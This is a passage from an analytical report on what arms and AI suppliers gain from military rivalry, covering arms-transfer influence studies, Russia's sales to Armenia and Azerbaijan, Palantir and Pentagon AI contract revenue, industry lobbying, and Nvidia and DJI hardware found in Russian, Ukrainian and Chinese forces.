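| Israel | 1 | 8 | 8 | Higher in minor conflicts |
| Italy | 2 | 6 | 8 | None found |
| Netherlands | 3 | 4 | 1 | Higher in wars, for recent customers |
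| Ukraine | 3 | 7 | 8 | None found |

Spain is unclear because Perlo-Freeman's summary includes it among the states more likely to sell during a conflict, but his detailed results don't.

War didn't make any of the eleven exporters less likely to sell. They sometimes held back, but mostly from small, poor countries that would have bought little anyway. Libya was an exception. France finished delivering artillery to the Libyan government only weeks before the 2011 civil war, then joined the war against it. India, Pakistan, Turkey and Saudi Arabia, which all have large military budgets, could buy from almost everyone. The best predictors of a sale were whether the country had recently bought from the same supplier and how much it was importing from others.

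Countries at war were more likely to import weapons, and they imported more of them. But war didn't make most of the eleven large exporters more likely to sell. Perlo-Freeman infers that the additional weapons came from the few that did sell more often to countries at war, chiefly Russia, or from smaller exporters. If so, war brings little new business to most large suppliers.

But his method can't establish this. It records only whether a supplier delivered any major weapons to a country in a given year. If the United States delivers ten aircraft to a customer one year and fifty the next, when war breaks out, the result is "yes" in both years. The analysis also compares countries with similar military budgets and similar imports from other suppliers. War tends to raise both, so the comparison may remove part of the increase it is meant to detect.

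The wars in the study are also mostly civil wars. Only the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the border war between Ethiopia and Eritrea were clearly between states. The conflicts between India and Pakistan and between Armenia and Azerbaijan never reached 1,000 deaths in a year during the period, so they aren't among the study's 30 wars. States that arm against each other for decades without a major war may be better customers than states fighting one.

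### Influence over the buyer

A state that loses money on its arms exports may still think them worthwhile if they give it influence. Sislin (1994), in *Arms as Influence*, collected 191 cases between 1950 and 1992 in which the United States used arms transfers to try to make a recipient do what it wanted. He coded each outcome as either a success or a failure. The Cato Institute reports that he counted 80 successes, or 42 per cent.

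Sislin then estimated how much each of 16 factors changed the odds of success when the others stayed the same. The United States was more likely to succeed when it offered rewards rather than made threats, and when it wanted the recipient to change its foreign policy. It also did better with civilian governments, with countries that got more of their weapons from it, and in the first half of the Cold War, when it was generally more powerful. The greater success with dependent customers fits the models of arms dealers, in which a buyer with no good alternative has to accept worse terms.

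The Cato Institute thinks 42 per cent is too high, because in 30 of the 80 successes the United States was simply trading weapons for something else. It got military bases in 20 cases and raw materials in five, and in the other five it persuaded the country to buy more American arms. Without these 30 cases, the success rate falls to 50 out of 161, or 31 per cent.

That correction probably goes too far, because it removes the successful purchases but keeps any that failed. If 20 attempts to buy such things had failed, the rate without any purchases would be 50 out of 141, or 35 per cent. A base is also a gain for the supplier, whether or not it counts as influence. The institute's other criticism is harder to answer. Sislin looked at immediate results, so a country that gave way once and resented it for years still counts as a success.

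Influence can also help a supplier keep weapons from its own rival. When the United States pressed Israel to stop defence exports to China, an Israeli official acknowledged that his country would have to obey, since it received $2 billion a year in American military aid. Threats have worked less well elsewhere. The Reagan administration reduced aid in about 20 cases in 1987 and 1988 because the recipients kept voting against the United States at the United Nations. A later analysis found no connection between changes in American support and the countries' votes.

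### Whether the weapons caused the agreement

Even if customers usually supported their suppliers' policies after a sale, that wouldn't prove that the weapons were the reason, because states tend to arm their friends, who may have supported those policies already. China doesn't sell to India, Israel has generally not sold to Arab states, and Russia sells less often to members of NATO, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Russia*.

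Suppose a supplier has ten friends, which support it on 80 per cent of issues, and ten other countries, which support it on 40 per cent. It sells weapons to eight of the friends and two of the others, and the sales do not change any country's positions. On average, customers will support it on 72 per cent of issues and non-customers on 48 per cent. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the supplier's choice of customers, though it could be mistaken for influence gained through the sales.

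The error can also understate what suppliers gain. A supplier may send the most arms to the countries it finds hardest to persuade, since it doesn't need to win over its friends. Large deliveries would then coincide with poor cooperation, even if each delivery improved cooperation a little.

*US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation* (Sullivan, Tessman and Li, 2011) tried to deal with both problems. They measured cooperation from records of events between the United States and the countries it aided, and controlled for how similar their governments' preferences already were. Some of their models allowed aid and cooperation to affect each other. With limited exceptions, more military aid led to less cooperation. An earlier version, Tessman and Sullivan's *Bang for the Buck*, which covers 1990 to 2004, calls this "reverse leverage". Countries that cooperated tended to get less aid afterwards,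 which gave them little reason to continue.

This doesn't directly contradict Sislin, because he studied how often particular demands succeeded, while Sullivan and her colleagues studied how a country behaved overall. A country could give way on four demands out of ten and still become less cooperative as its aid increased. Their data also begin after the Cold War, and Sislin had found that American attempts at influence worked less well in that war's later decades.

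It is also uncertain whether the aid itself caused the damage. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) accepts that recipients of more conditional military aid cooperate less on security, but treats this as only an apparent failure and proposes instead that counterterrorism aid works as a kind of insurance.

Better evidence would come from changes in arms supply that are unrelated to the buyer's politics. Beppu uses such changes to study conflict. When a war ends in one region, its suppliers send more weapons to customers in other regions, regardless of what those customers have done. He finds that the additional weapons make conflict more likely. He doesn't test whether they also make the customers more obedient, though a similar comparison could show this.

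Archives can show more directly how a sale affected negotiations. Spindel (2023) used American government records in *Arms for influence* and found that weapons often gave the buyer leverage over the supplier. Taiwan, which could point to its record as a loyal ally, got more and better weapons by complaining that Washington was neglecting it. Pakistan tried the same approach and failed.

In the 1960s King Hussein of Jordan often told American officials that he might accept Soviet weapons. The Americans expected arming Jordan to complicate their relations with Israel, but they felt they had to do it to keep him from turning to the Soviet Union. Superpower rivalry thus brought the United States a customer but also reduced its influence over that customer. Spindel's two main cases can't show how often this happens, but they offer one explanation of why more aid might come with less cooperation.

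A supplier's strongest threat is to stop deliveries. Governments hesitate to use it because the customer may buy elsewhere, according to *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation on Iraq and Pakistan. It argues that a customer may comply, bargain, put up with the shortage or find new suppliers, depending on whether it can get the weapons from someone else and whether it believes the supplier cares about its security. The Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* disputes the common assumption that a country cut off by the United States will quickly replace it. An embargo can therefore give the supplier some leverage even in a competitive market, though the supplier may lose the customer's trust.

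### Russia, Armenia and Azerbaijan

Russia armed both sides of the long conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian territory inside Azerbaijan. From 2011 to 2020 it supplied 94 per cent of Armenia's imports of major arms and 60 per cent of Azerbaijan's, according to SIPRI. Azerbaijan's total imports of these arms were 8.2 times Armenia's, so Russia delivered roughly five times as much to Azerbaijan as to Armenia. Yet Russia regularly claimed that its sales would produce parity, according to *Russia Proclaims 'Parity' in Arms Sales to Armenia and Azerbaijan*.

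Russia sold weapons to both Armenia and Azerbaijan, but on different terms. Armenia, an ally that hosted Russian military bases, often got weapons at a discount or as aid, while Azerbaijan reportedly paid full price. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said in 2018 that his country had spent about $5 billion on Russian military equipment. That is the buyer's round figure and doesn't account for Russia's costs, but Russia clearly earned far more from Azerbaijan than from Armenia.

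Russia's sales to one side didn't always bring it an order from the other. In 2016 it supplied Armenia with Iskander missiles, which have a range of 300 kilometres, but Azerbaijan bought a similar missile, the LORA, from Israel in 2018. By then Israel was becoming Azerbaijan's main supplier, with 69 per cent of its arms imports in 2016–20 compared with Russia's 17 per cent, according to Caucasus Watch's *Armenia and Azerbaijan in SIPRI’s Arms transfer database for 2020*. Vesperoni's dealer could sell arms to both sides because neither had another supplier, whereas Azerbaijan had oil money and a choice of suppliers.

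Russia's gain in influence is harder to judge. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, wrote that Moscow used its position as a major supplier to maintain its influence over Azerbaijan. According to *Armenia's New Ballistic Missiles Will Shake Up the Neighborhood*, in The National Interest, the sales made both countries more dependent on Russia. But Russia was also a leading mediator in the conflict, and Armenia relied on it for protection as well as weapons, so Russia would have had some influence without selling anything to Azerbaijan.

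Those sales were reducing Armenian goodwill towards Russia long before the 2020 war. In *Yerevan Angry at Russian Arms Sales to Baku*, an Armenian analyst said his country's leaders no longer believed Moscow was maintaining the balance of power. Armenia cooled towards Russia after Russia stayed neutral in the fighting of April 2016.

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan attacked Armenian-held Nagorno-Karabakh and won a six-week war in which about 5,700 people died. Both armies used Russian weapons, and Russian-made missiles and artillery reportedly destroyed Russian-made armoured vehicles. Russia's influence hadn't prevented the war, but at first the outcome seemed to strengthen Russia's position. Russia brokered the ceasefire and sent peacekeepers to the part of Nagorno-Karabakh that Armenians still held.

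That advantage lasted less than three years. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the territory in about a day, and the Russian peacekeepers didn't stop it. Nearly all the Armenian inhabitants fled. Armenia then froze its participation in the Russian-led military alliance and turned to France and India for weapons. The peacekeepers left in 2024. Russia lost little revenue, since Armenia was a small customer that often paid reduced prices, but the political loss was much larger because Armenia had been its only formal ally in the South Caucasus.

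Russia's sales to both sides were only part of the reason Armenia looked for new suppliers. From February 2022 Russia needed its weapons for its own war in Ukraine. Gallea's 2023 study, which Beppu summarises, found that suppliers send fewer weapons to other countries after they enter a large war. Armenia might therefore have had to look elsewhere even if Russia had never sold weapons to Azerbaijan.

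## What AI suppliers earn from military demand

Most AI suppliers are private companies, so unlike Russia in the Caucasus, they have to judge a military sale mainly by the money it brings in. The largest suppliers earn only a small part of their revenue from military customers. Military demand matters far more to Palantir and to Anduril, an American maker of drones and other autonomous weapons. The Schwarzwälder Bote, a German newspaper, reported that both companies entered SIPRI's ranking of the hundred largest arms companies in December 2026. The ranking covers 2025, when the hundred companies' arms revenue rose by 7.7 per cent.

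### Palantir, Anduril and SpaceX

Palantir is the most useful company to examine because it reports its government and commercial sales separately. In 2025 governments provided $2.4 billion of its $4.5 billion revenue. But Palantir (2026) announced that its US commercial revenue overtook its US government revenue for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares that quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026) gives the US figures for the 2025 quarter.

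| Palantir's customers | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $486 million | $953 million | 96% |
| US businesses | $397 million | $984 million | 148% |
| Outside the United States | About $300 million | $376 million | About 25% |
| All customers | $1.18 billion | $2.31 billion | 96% |

The US government provided 41 per cent of Palantir's revenue in both quarters. It almost doubled its spending, but American businesses, which aren't arming against rival states, increased theirs even faster. Businesses were presumably attracted by better AI models and software, which probably explain some of the government's purchases too. Military rivalry may well have added to government demand, but these figures don't show that it was the main cause of Palantir's growth.

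Even the 41 per cent overstates what the US military pays. *Palantir-Aktie dennoch im Minus* (Walter and Kurschat, 2026) names the Department of Homeland Security as another of Palantir's government customers. Rankings can combine military and other government revenue. Defense News' *Drones, AI and robotics challenge order of top 100 defense firms* (2025) put Palantir's defence revenue for 2024 at nearly $1.6 billion, about what the company earned from all its government customers that year.

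To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose the military accounts for 70 per cent of Palantir's US government revenue, and a third of that military revenue comes from work that wouldn't exist without a rival state. Rivalry would then have brought in about $220 million in the third quarter of 2026, or just under 10 per cent of the company's revenue. The second percentage would be hard to estimate even with access to the contracts. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the US military has used Maven's technology to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The opponent was another major military power only in Ukraine.

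Palantir made a net profit of $1.13 billion in the quarter, or 49 per cent of its revenue. That figure covers all its customers, so its military business could be more or less profitable than the rest. Maven may be getting more profitable as more people use it, since such software has a high upfront installation cost. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level.

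Anduril was much smaller than Palantir when it first appeared in the Defense News ranking, which used 2024 revenue. It came 93rd, two places below the drone maker Kratos, which had $989 million in defence revenue, so Anduril must have had less. Toh and Ayoub find that Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most comparable contractors. Some of that growth came at other suppliers' expense. If the Pentagon moves an order from one company to another, the second gains, but suppliers as a group earn no more from the rivalry.

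SpaceX is far larger than either company. Investing News Network's *The Biggest US Defense Contractors and ETFs* (2026) gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $14.58 billion, including $7.56 billion from its AI business. In November alone, SpaceX launched two satellites for the US Space Force and one for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The armed forces also communicate through its Starlink satellite network. But revenue from launches and other space work rose by only 6 per cent in a year, and revenue from Starlink by 69 per cent, while total revenue rose by 161 per cent. The AI business accounts for most of that increase, and the total doesn't show how much of the AI income is military.

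### Contract ceilings and budgets

In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Each award was worth up to $200 million, but a company is paid only for the work the government orders. If the Pentagon ordered $40 million of work that cost $35 million to do, the company would make a profit of $5 million.

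Even the full $200 million ceiling would be a small sum for these companies. Anthropic said its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, had passed $5 billion by August 2025. If the Pentagon had spent the full amount in one year, it would have added 4 per cent. The ceiling is 0.4 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which Fortune reported was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, and less than 0.1 per cent of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had in 2024. SpaceX, which took over xAI in 2026, now takes in $200 million in less than a day and a half.

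Contracts with larger ceilings can also disappoint. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion to supply soldiers with headsets combining augmented reality and AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since moved the contract to Anduril. Their report lists several other large sums that are easy to mistake for an AI company's income.

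| Programme | Sum | Why it isn't one supplier's yearly AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Army agreement with Palantir (2025) | Up to $10 billion | The Army may order less |
| Pentagon cloud contract (2022) | Up to $9 billion | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share it |
| Maven Smart System | Nearly $1.3 billion | The spending runs to 2029 |
| Drones to fly alongside Air Force crews | $8.9 billion | It covers five years and includes the aircraft |
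| Autonomous systems, 2026 budget request | $13.4 billion | It includes whole drones and other weapons |

Toh and Ayoub estimate that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. That figure combines contract ceilings with spending plans for different years, so it doesn't measure annual demand. The $13.4 billion request is a better measure, though still a rough one, because it includes a lot of hardware and leaves out AI for maintenance, supply and office work. It is only about 1.3 per cent of a defence budget of $1 trillion. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon can also keep their AI spending secret.

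Some of this demand clearly comes from rivalry with other states. Toh and Ayoub trace the Pentagon's investment in drones partly to the war in Ukraine, and Congress has provided $25 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that will use AI to detect and counter threats. Demand for a general-purpose chatbot for military offices is less clearly tied to rivalry, because any large organisation might buy one. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in AI contracts across the federal government, which includes departments that have no military opponent.

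Some gains may also not yet appear in suppliers' accounts. A 2025 law added $156 billion to American military spending, most of it for weapons and equipment. Mark Cancian, a defence budget specialist, says in Defense News' *Defense firms soar on ample military spending, testing manufacturing schemes* (2026) that the money will take years to reach companies' accounts. An AI supplier could therefore have spent more on hiring staff and building prototypes in response to the rivalry than it has earned from it so far.

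### How AI companies see the Pentagon

Although the sums are small, many AI companies want the Pentagon's business. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies of varying size, age and experience with military work, then interviewed some of them. He found that the commercial AI industry considers the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

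Traditional military contracts specify in advance what the supplier must deliver. This works better for trucks than for AI systems, which developers improve through repeated trials on the customer's data. The companies preferred contracts they could win quickly, negotiate, and change as the work went on. Bowne recommends wider use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the Pentagon's usual purchasing rules.

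Bowne's findings count against the common idea that commercial AI companies avoid military work on principle. They don't show that the work is profitable, since a company may like a customer for its size, its interesting problems or its mission. Bowne was serving in the US military, and companies with strong objections to military work may have been less likely to answer his questions. He finished his research in February 2023, before the Pentagon made large awards to the companies that now lead the industry.

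Selling to the Pentagon is still difficult. Mina Faltas, head of the investment firm Washington Harbour Partners, said in late 2026 that companies must still approach each of the department's many divisions separately, according to UA.News' *Defense tech venture investment reached $37.9 billion* (2026). This favours companies that can afford to wait for their first large order.

### What suppliers gain by invoking a rival

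A supplier can benefit from rivalry without selling anything to an army. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the idea of an AI arms race with China is a critical asset for American AI firms. It wins them support from their own government, and perhaps from other governments that want to keep up. It also lets them portray regulation as harmful to the nation, and makes them seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail.

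AI Now says the industry has used this argument since the mid-2010s to oppose a federal privacy law, a 2022 package of competition reforms and an AI accountability bill. In recent years the benefits have grown from lighter regulation to direct investment, subsidies and faster approval of infrastructure. OpenAI has argued that national security requires broad rights to train AI on copyrighted work, which would save it money whether or not any army used its models. It has also threatened to move its business elsewhere if the US government doesn't support it enough.

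Companies evidently think that citing competition with China helps them oppose AI regulation. The Responsible Statecraft opinion piece *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China.

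It's harder to show that any bill failed for this reason. The privacy and competition bills threatened powerful companies, which would have fought them even if China had no AI industry. Evidence that legislators changed their votes because of China would be stronger. Andreessen's account comes closest, but he is an investor describing his own persuasiveness. By late 2026, the argument was no longer keeping regulation off the agenda. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reported that the industry's lobbying jumped in the third quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and new rules became more likely.

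CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Stanford University estimate that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. A 2020 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, estimated that the Chinese military probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. If both estimates are roughly right, state investment has been worth more to Chinese AI companies than military orders. But China also wants a strong AI industry for economic reasons, so it would have made some of these investments even without a rival.

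The same is true in Europe, where the European Commission has announced €20 billion for data centres large enough to train the biggest AI models, partly to depend less on American technology. Nvidia, an American company, still stands to gain because the new data centres need chips. Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI", and AI Now sees its campaign for the idea as a way to find new customers.

Suppliers can benefit from claims about a rival that they didn't make themselves. In December 2026 President Trump urged Congress to approve $1.5 trillion in military spending, and claimed that China was spending more than $4 trillion. SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025. Companies that sell to the Pentagon would benefit from the larger budget.

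Investors have also responded to the prospect of military demand. UA.News, citing Fortune and the data company PitchBook, reports that venture funds put a record $37.9 billion into defence technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarter's total. Investors had valued some young companies at 17 to 50 times their revenue, which would value a company with $20 million in sales at $340 million to $1 billion.

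A company has to use investment, which isn't revenue, to build a business that justifies the price investors paid. The clear gains go to founders and early investors who sell their shares while expectations are high. Faltas thinks the market can be called a bubble, and Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens has said valuations of mid-stage defence start-ups are detached from reality. If tensions eased, these companies could lose much of their value before making a profit from rivalry.

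### Lobbying and political donations

OpenSecrets, an American organisation that tracks money in politics, found that dozens of AI-focused defence companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. That was over 60 per cent more than a year earlier, while spending by traditional arms companies stayed flat, according to Defense Daily (2026). The wider AI industry has also expanded its lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) reports that lobbyists' activity on AI issues grew by 265 per cent in three years.

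Second-quarter 2026 figures from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), Legis1 (2026) and *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms* show the relative size of this growth.

| Company or group | Lobbying, second quarter of 2026 | Change from first quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | +26% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $3.17 million | +23% |
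| Palantir | $2.08 million | +5% |
| Eight largest US defence contractors | $19.68 million | −3.3% |

The eight contractors spent almost twice as much on lobbying in three months as the AI-focused defence companies spent in nine. AI companies' lobbying is growing fast, but from a low level.

Much of AI companies' lobbying concerns issues other than military orders. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's main issues, along with defence procurement. A smaller company may lobby on a narrower set of issues. Torch.ai, for example, concentrates on AI provisions in the annual law that authorises the Pentagon's activities, according to Truthout's *Once a niche topic in federal lobbying, AI is now a major*.

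The amount a company spends on lobbying doesn't show how much it gains from it. If two companies compete for the same contract and both hire more lobbyists, their efforts may cancel out, much as the buyers' weapons do in Vesperoni's model. The contract then goes to the company that would have won it anyway, and both have spent more.

Political donations raise the same problem. Mother Jones' *Defense contractors are pouring millions into Donald Trump's vanity projects* (2026) found that seven large contractors, including Palantir and Amazon, had together given more than $40 million to projects and events favoured by President Trump. Public Citizen calculated that after Palantir and Amazon gave money for his White House ballroom, Palantir received over $1 billion in new government awards and Amazon $256 million. There is no evidence of an explicit exchange, and Palantir denies discussing gifts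 in return for contracts. Both companies already had substantial Pentagon business and would probably have won new work without donating. Bill Hartung, who studies the arms industry, suggests that companies fear being left out if they don't pay, which would make the donations partly a cost of keeping the government as a customer.

Companies also try to influence the rules for military AI. Valori's *IA militare e lobbying* reports that SIPRI researchers found arms makers, start-ups, technology giants and model companies using similar methods, including personal contacts, hiring between government and industry, and seats at policy forums. Newer defence companies in particular tell the public that their products are needed to win a conflict between East and West.

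Governments have good reasons to consult AI suppliers, which understand the technology better than most officials do. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that if officials can't tell technical advice from lobbying, states may lose their independence even while they keep the formal right to decide. Weak rules would help suppliers by keeping more products on sale, but they could also hurt careful suppliers, which would have to compete with companies that spend less on testing.

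### Calls for slower development

Several leaders of AI companies asked for a slower race in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if their companies simply profited from it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the call.

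In November, Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The leading AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei doesn't support a general pause.

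David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article from December 2026. The suspicion is reasonable. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a waiting period may help whoever is ahead when it begins. Anthropic also lobbies on export controls, which can hold back its Chinese competitors. But Sacks isn't neutral either. AI Now counts him among the industry representatives who have moved into government.

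Whether the plan benefits its supporters depends largely on which companies it would restrict. Amodei's rules apply to the companies building the most advanced models, including his own, so a small company with a weaker model might escape most of the burden. The power to block training could hurt a leading company far more than the paperwork would. But supporting a law that Congress may never pass requires little of these chief executives, and none of them has stopped developing stronger models while waiting for one.

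The employees' letter is harder to explain as a commercial strategy, since slower development could reduce the value of the signatories' shares and threaten their jobs. They may have accepted that risk because they fear what the technology could do. But the letter and Amodei's plan concern how fast companies develop AI, and a company could support both and keep selling its existing models to the military.

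### What military work costs AI companies

Staff opposition can lose a company military business, as Google's experience shows. Google was one of the first companies to work on Maven, which began in 2017. Employees protested in 2018, and the company then banned the use of its AI for weapons. It lifted the ban in February 2025, despite continuing protests. While the ban was in place, Maven grew from a pilot project into a permanent programme, with Palantir as its best-known supplier.

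The lost revenue was small for a company of Google's size. The Pentagon plans to spend $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System over several years, and even if Google had won all of it, the total would have been less than half a per cent of its revenue for a single year. Losing skilled researchers over military work could cost more, but nobody knows how many left, or declined to join, for that reason. A company that refuses military work may also lose employees who want to do it.

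Losing foreign customers can cost a supplier more. Palantir's revenue outside the United States grew by about a quarter in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its American revenue more than doubled. Some foreign governments and companies may be wary of a supplier so close to the US military. Palantir may also have focused mostly on its home market, where demand was strongest. The slower growth abroad isn't enough on its own to distinguish between these explanations.

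Chip companies lose more from the rivalry itself than from any military contract. AI Now calls the arms race a double-edged sword for them because American export restrictions have closed off a huge market, notably for Nvidia in China. Oracle also objected to the restrictions, even though it sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Such a company would have to weigh lost civilian sales abroad against military revenue at home, as in the example of the cloud company whose military business doubled while its total profit fell.

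Data centres can also become targets. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon Web Services confirmed that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had caused damage. Amazon sells cloud services to the US military, but these centres also served banks and other civilian customers in the region, and they might have been hit even if the company had no military contracts. Either way, the repairs and lost business are costs of conflict that military sales figures leave out.

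## AI hardware found in the forces of rival states

A company's accounts cover only the customers it invoices. Chips and small drones often change hands several times after the first sale, and some end up with armies their makers never dealt with. Investigators have found these products in the wreckage of weapons and named in the Chinese military's tenders, which are public invitations to bid. Most of this evidence concerns Nvidia and the Chinese drone maker DJI.

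### Nvidia modules in Russian and Ukrainian drones

Nvidia's Jetson is a small computer that lets a robot or drone analyse camera images on board. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells Jetson Orin modules to students, developers and start-ups, and that the modules are not available in Russia. One costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*.

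Russia has obtained Nvidia's Jetson microcomputers. The Institute for Science and International Security identified a Jetson in the Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, where it helps to find and track targets. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported a Jetson Orin in another attack drone, the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has probably used the V2U in combat without human control, since the drones Ukraine intercepted lacked the parts an operator would need to steer them. In August 2026 Ukraine announced that it had found a Jetson in the Monokhrom, a new Russian missile, according to ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

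Ukraine also uses drones that run on Jetson Orin computers. The drone maker Quantum Systems has more than 500 of these Vector reconnaissance drones deployed there, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. They find targets for heavier strike drones. Quantum Systems supplies Ukraine openly, but the modules in Russian weapons are harder to trace.

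Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales to the country in 2022. The module in the missile came out a year later, as OODA Loop points out, so it can't be left over from earlier sales. Nvidia responded that many resellers offer used Jetsons and that it can't track products after selling them. But HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that markings on the processor suggest it was new in October 2025. That was only ten months before Ukraine announced the find, which left little time for a first owner to use and resell the module. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) reports that newly made Western components still reach Russia within months of production.

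The Nvidia module in the V2U drone came inside a Leetop A203, a small computer built in China, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. Nvidia or one of its distributors presumably sold the module at the ordinary price. Leetop would have earned a margin on the finished computer, and whoever took it to Russia may have earned another. Without the invoices, it is unclear how much each made, or whether Leetop knew where its computers were going.

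Nvidia's revenue from these modules must be small. Even at $2,000 per module, fitting one to each of 500 Vector drones would cost $1 million, and fitting one to each of 10,000 Russian weapons would cost $20 million. Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the financial year ending in January 2025.

Bondar's study, which covers many parts besides the Jetson, identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones and sorted them by the country where each manufacturer has its headquarters. American companies accounted for 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of the total. Reports that most of the V2U's parts were Chinese do not necessarily contradict this, because they also counted motors, power systems and other parts that Bondar's study left out. The study also counts an American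 chip as American even if a Chinese dealer sold it to Russia, so the percentages show whose technology Russia depends on, not who sold it.

Most of these finds come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which chooses which wrecks to publicise and uses them to argue for tighter sanctions. In its replies, Nvidia doesn't dispute that the modules are genuine. But no one can tell from a few wrecks how many weapons carry one. According to the Kyiv Post, Ukrainian intelligence itself says that operators still guide the Lancet in real time, while Russia tries to add Jetson-based targeting.

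### DJI drones in both armies

Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, DJI's small camera drones became common in both armies. In March 2022 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, accused the company of helping Russian forces guide missiles and kill civilians. DJI rejected the accusation but admitted it knew of footage apparently showing Russian troops with its drones, according to Euronews (2022).

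In late April 2022, DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine, saying the decision was about its principles and not about either country (Gordon 2022, *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia*). DJI says it doesn't sell or adapt drones for military use, or service drones it knows armies are using, according to the BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine*. It had also promised to drop distributors that wouldn't agree to turn away customers with clear military plans, according to CNN's *Chinese drone maker DJI halts business in Russia and Ukraine* (2022).

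DJI drones kept appearing at the front. A researcher interviewed by NPR (2023) had examined more than 1,000 cases of drone use over the previous year, mostly from videos on social media. She could identify the type of drone in half of them, and DJI made more than half of those. Both armies had adapted the drones to drop explosives. The sample may exaggerate DJI's share, because a familiar model is easier to recognise, and the videos can't show when or where someone bought the drones.

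Ukraine has since built up its own production. According to CSIS, 96.2 per cent of the drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024 came from Ukrainian manufacturers, so DJI's share was at most 3.8 per cent. That share probably understates how much Ukraine relied on DJI, since a reconnaissance drone can fly many missions, while many attack drones fly only one. RUSI (2025) found Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors throughout Ukrainian-made drones, even as China was restricting Ukraine's access to some materials. Chinese parts makers as a group therefore supply both sides, though a particular company may supply only one.

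The suspension may have cost DJI little. If a volunteer buys a drone in another country and takes it to the front, DJI still receives its usual price, and the shop or dealer takes the mark-up. Sales figures for neighbouring countries before and after April 2022 would show whether this happened on a large scale, but DJI doesn't publish them. The company also had a commercial reason to stop, because it sells drones to civilians worldwide and a reputation as an arms supplier could cost it more than it would earn from two armies.

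### Chinese military tenders for American chips

Tenders from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), provide broader evidence than wreckage because they cover equipment that never reaches a battlefield. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched purchase records from Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies. It found that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips it could identify, and it found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of the same centre, later reviewed thousands of AI-related military requests. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, conducted the most detailed study and announced its results in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

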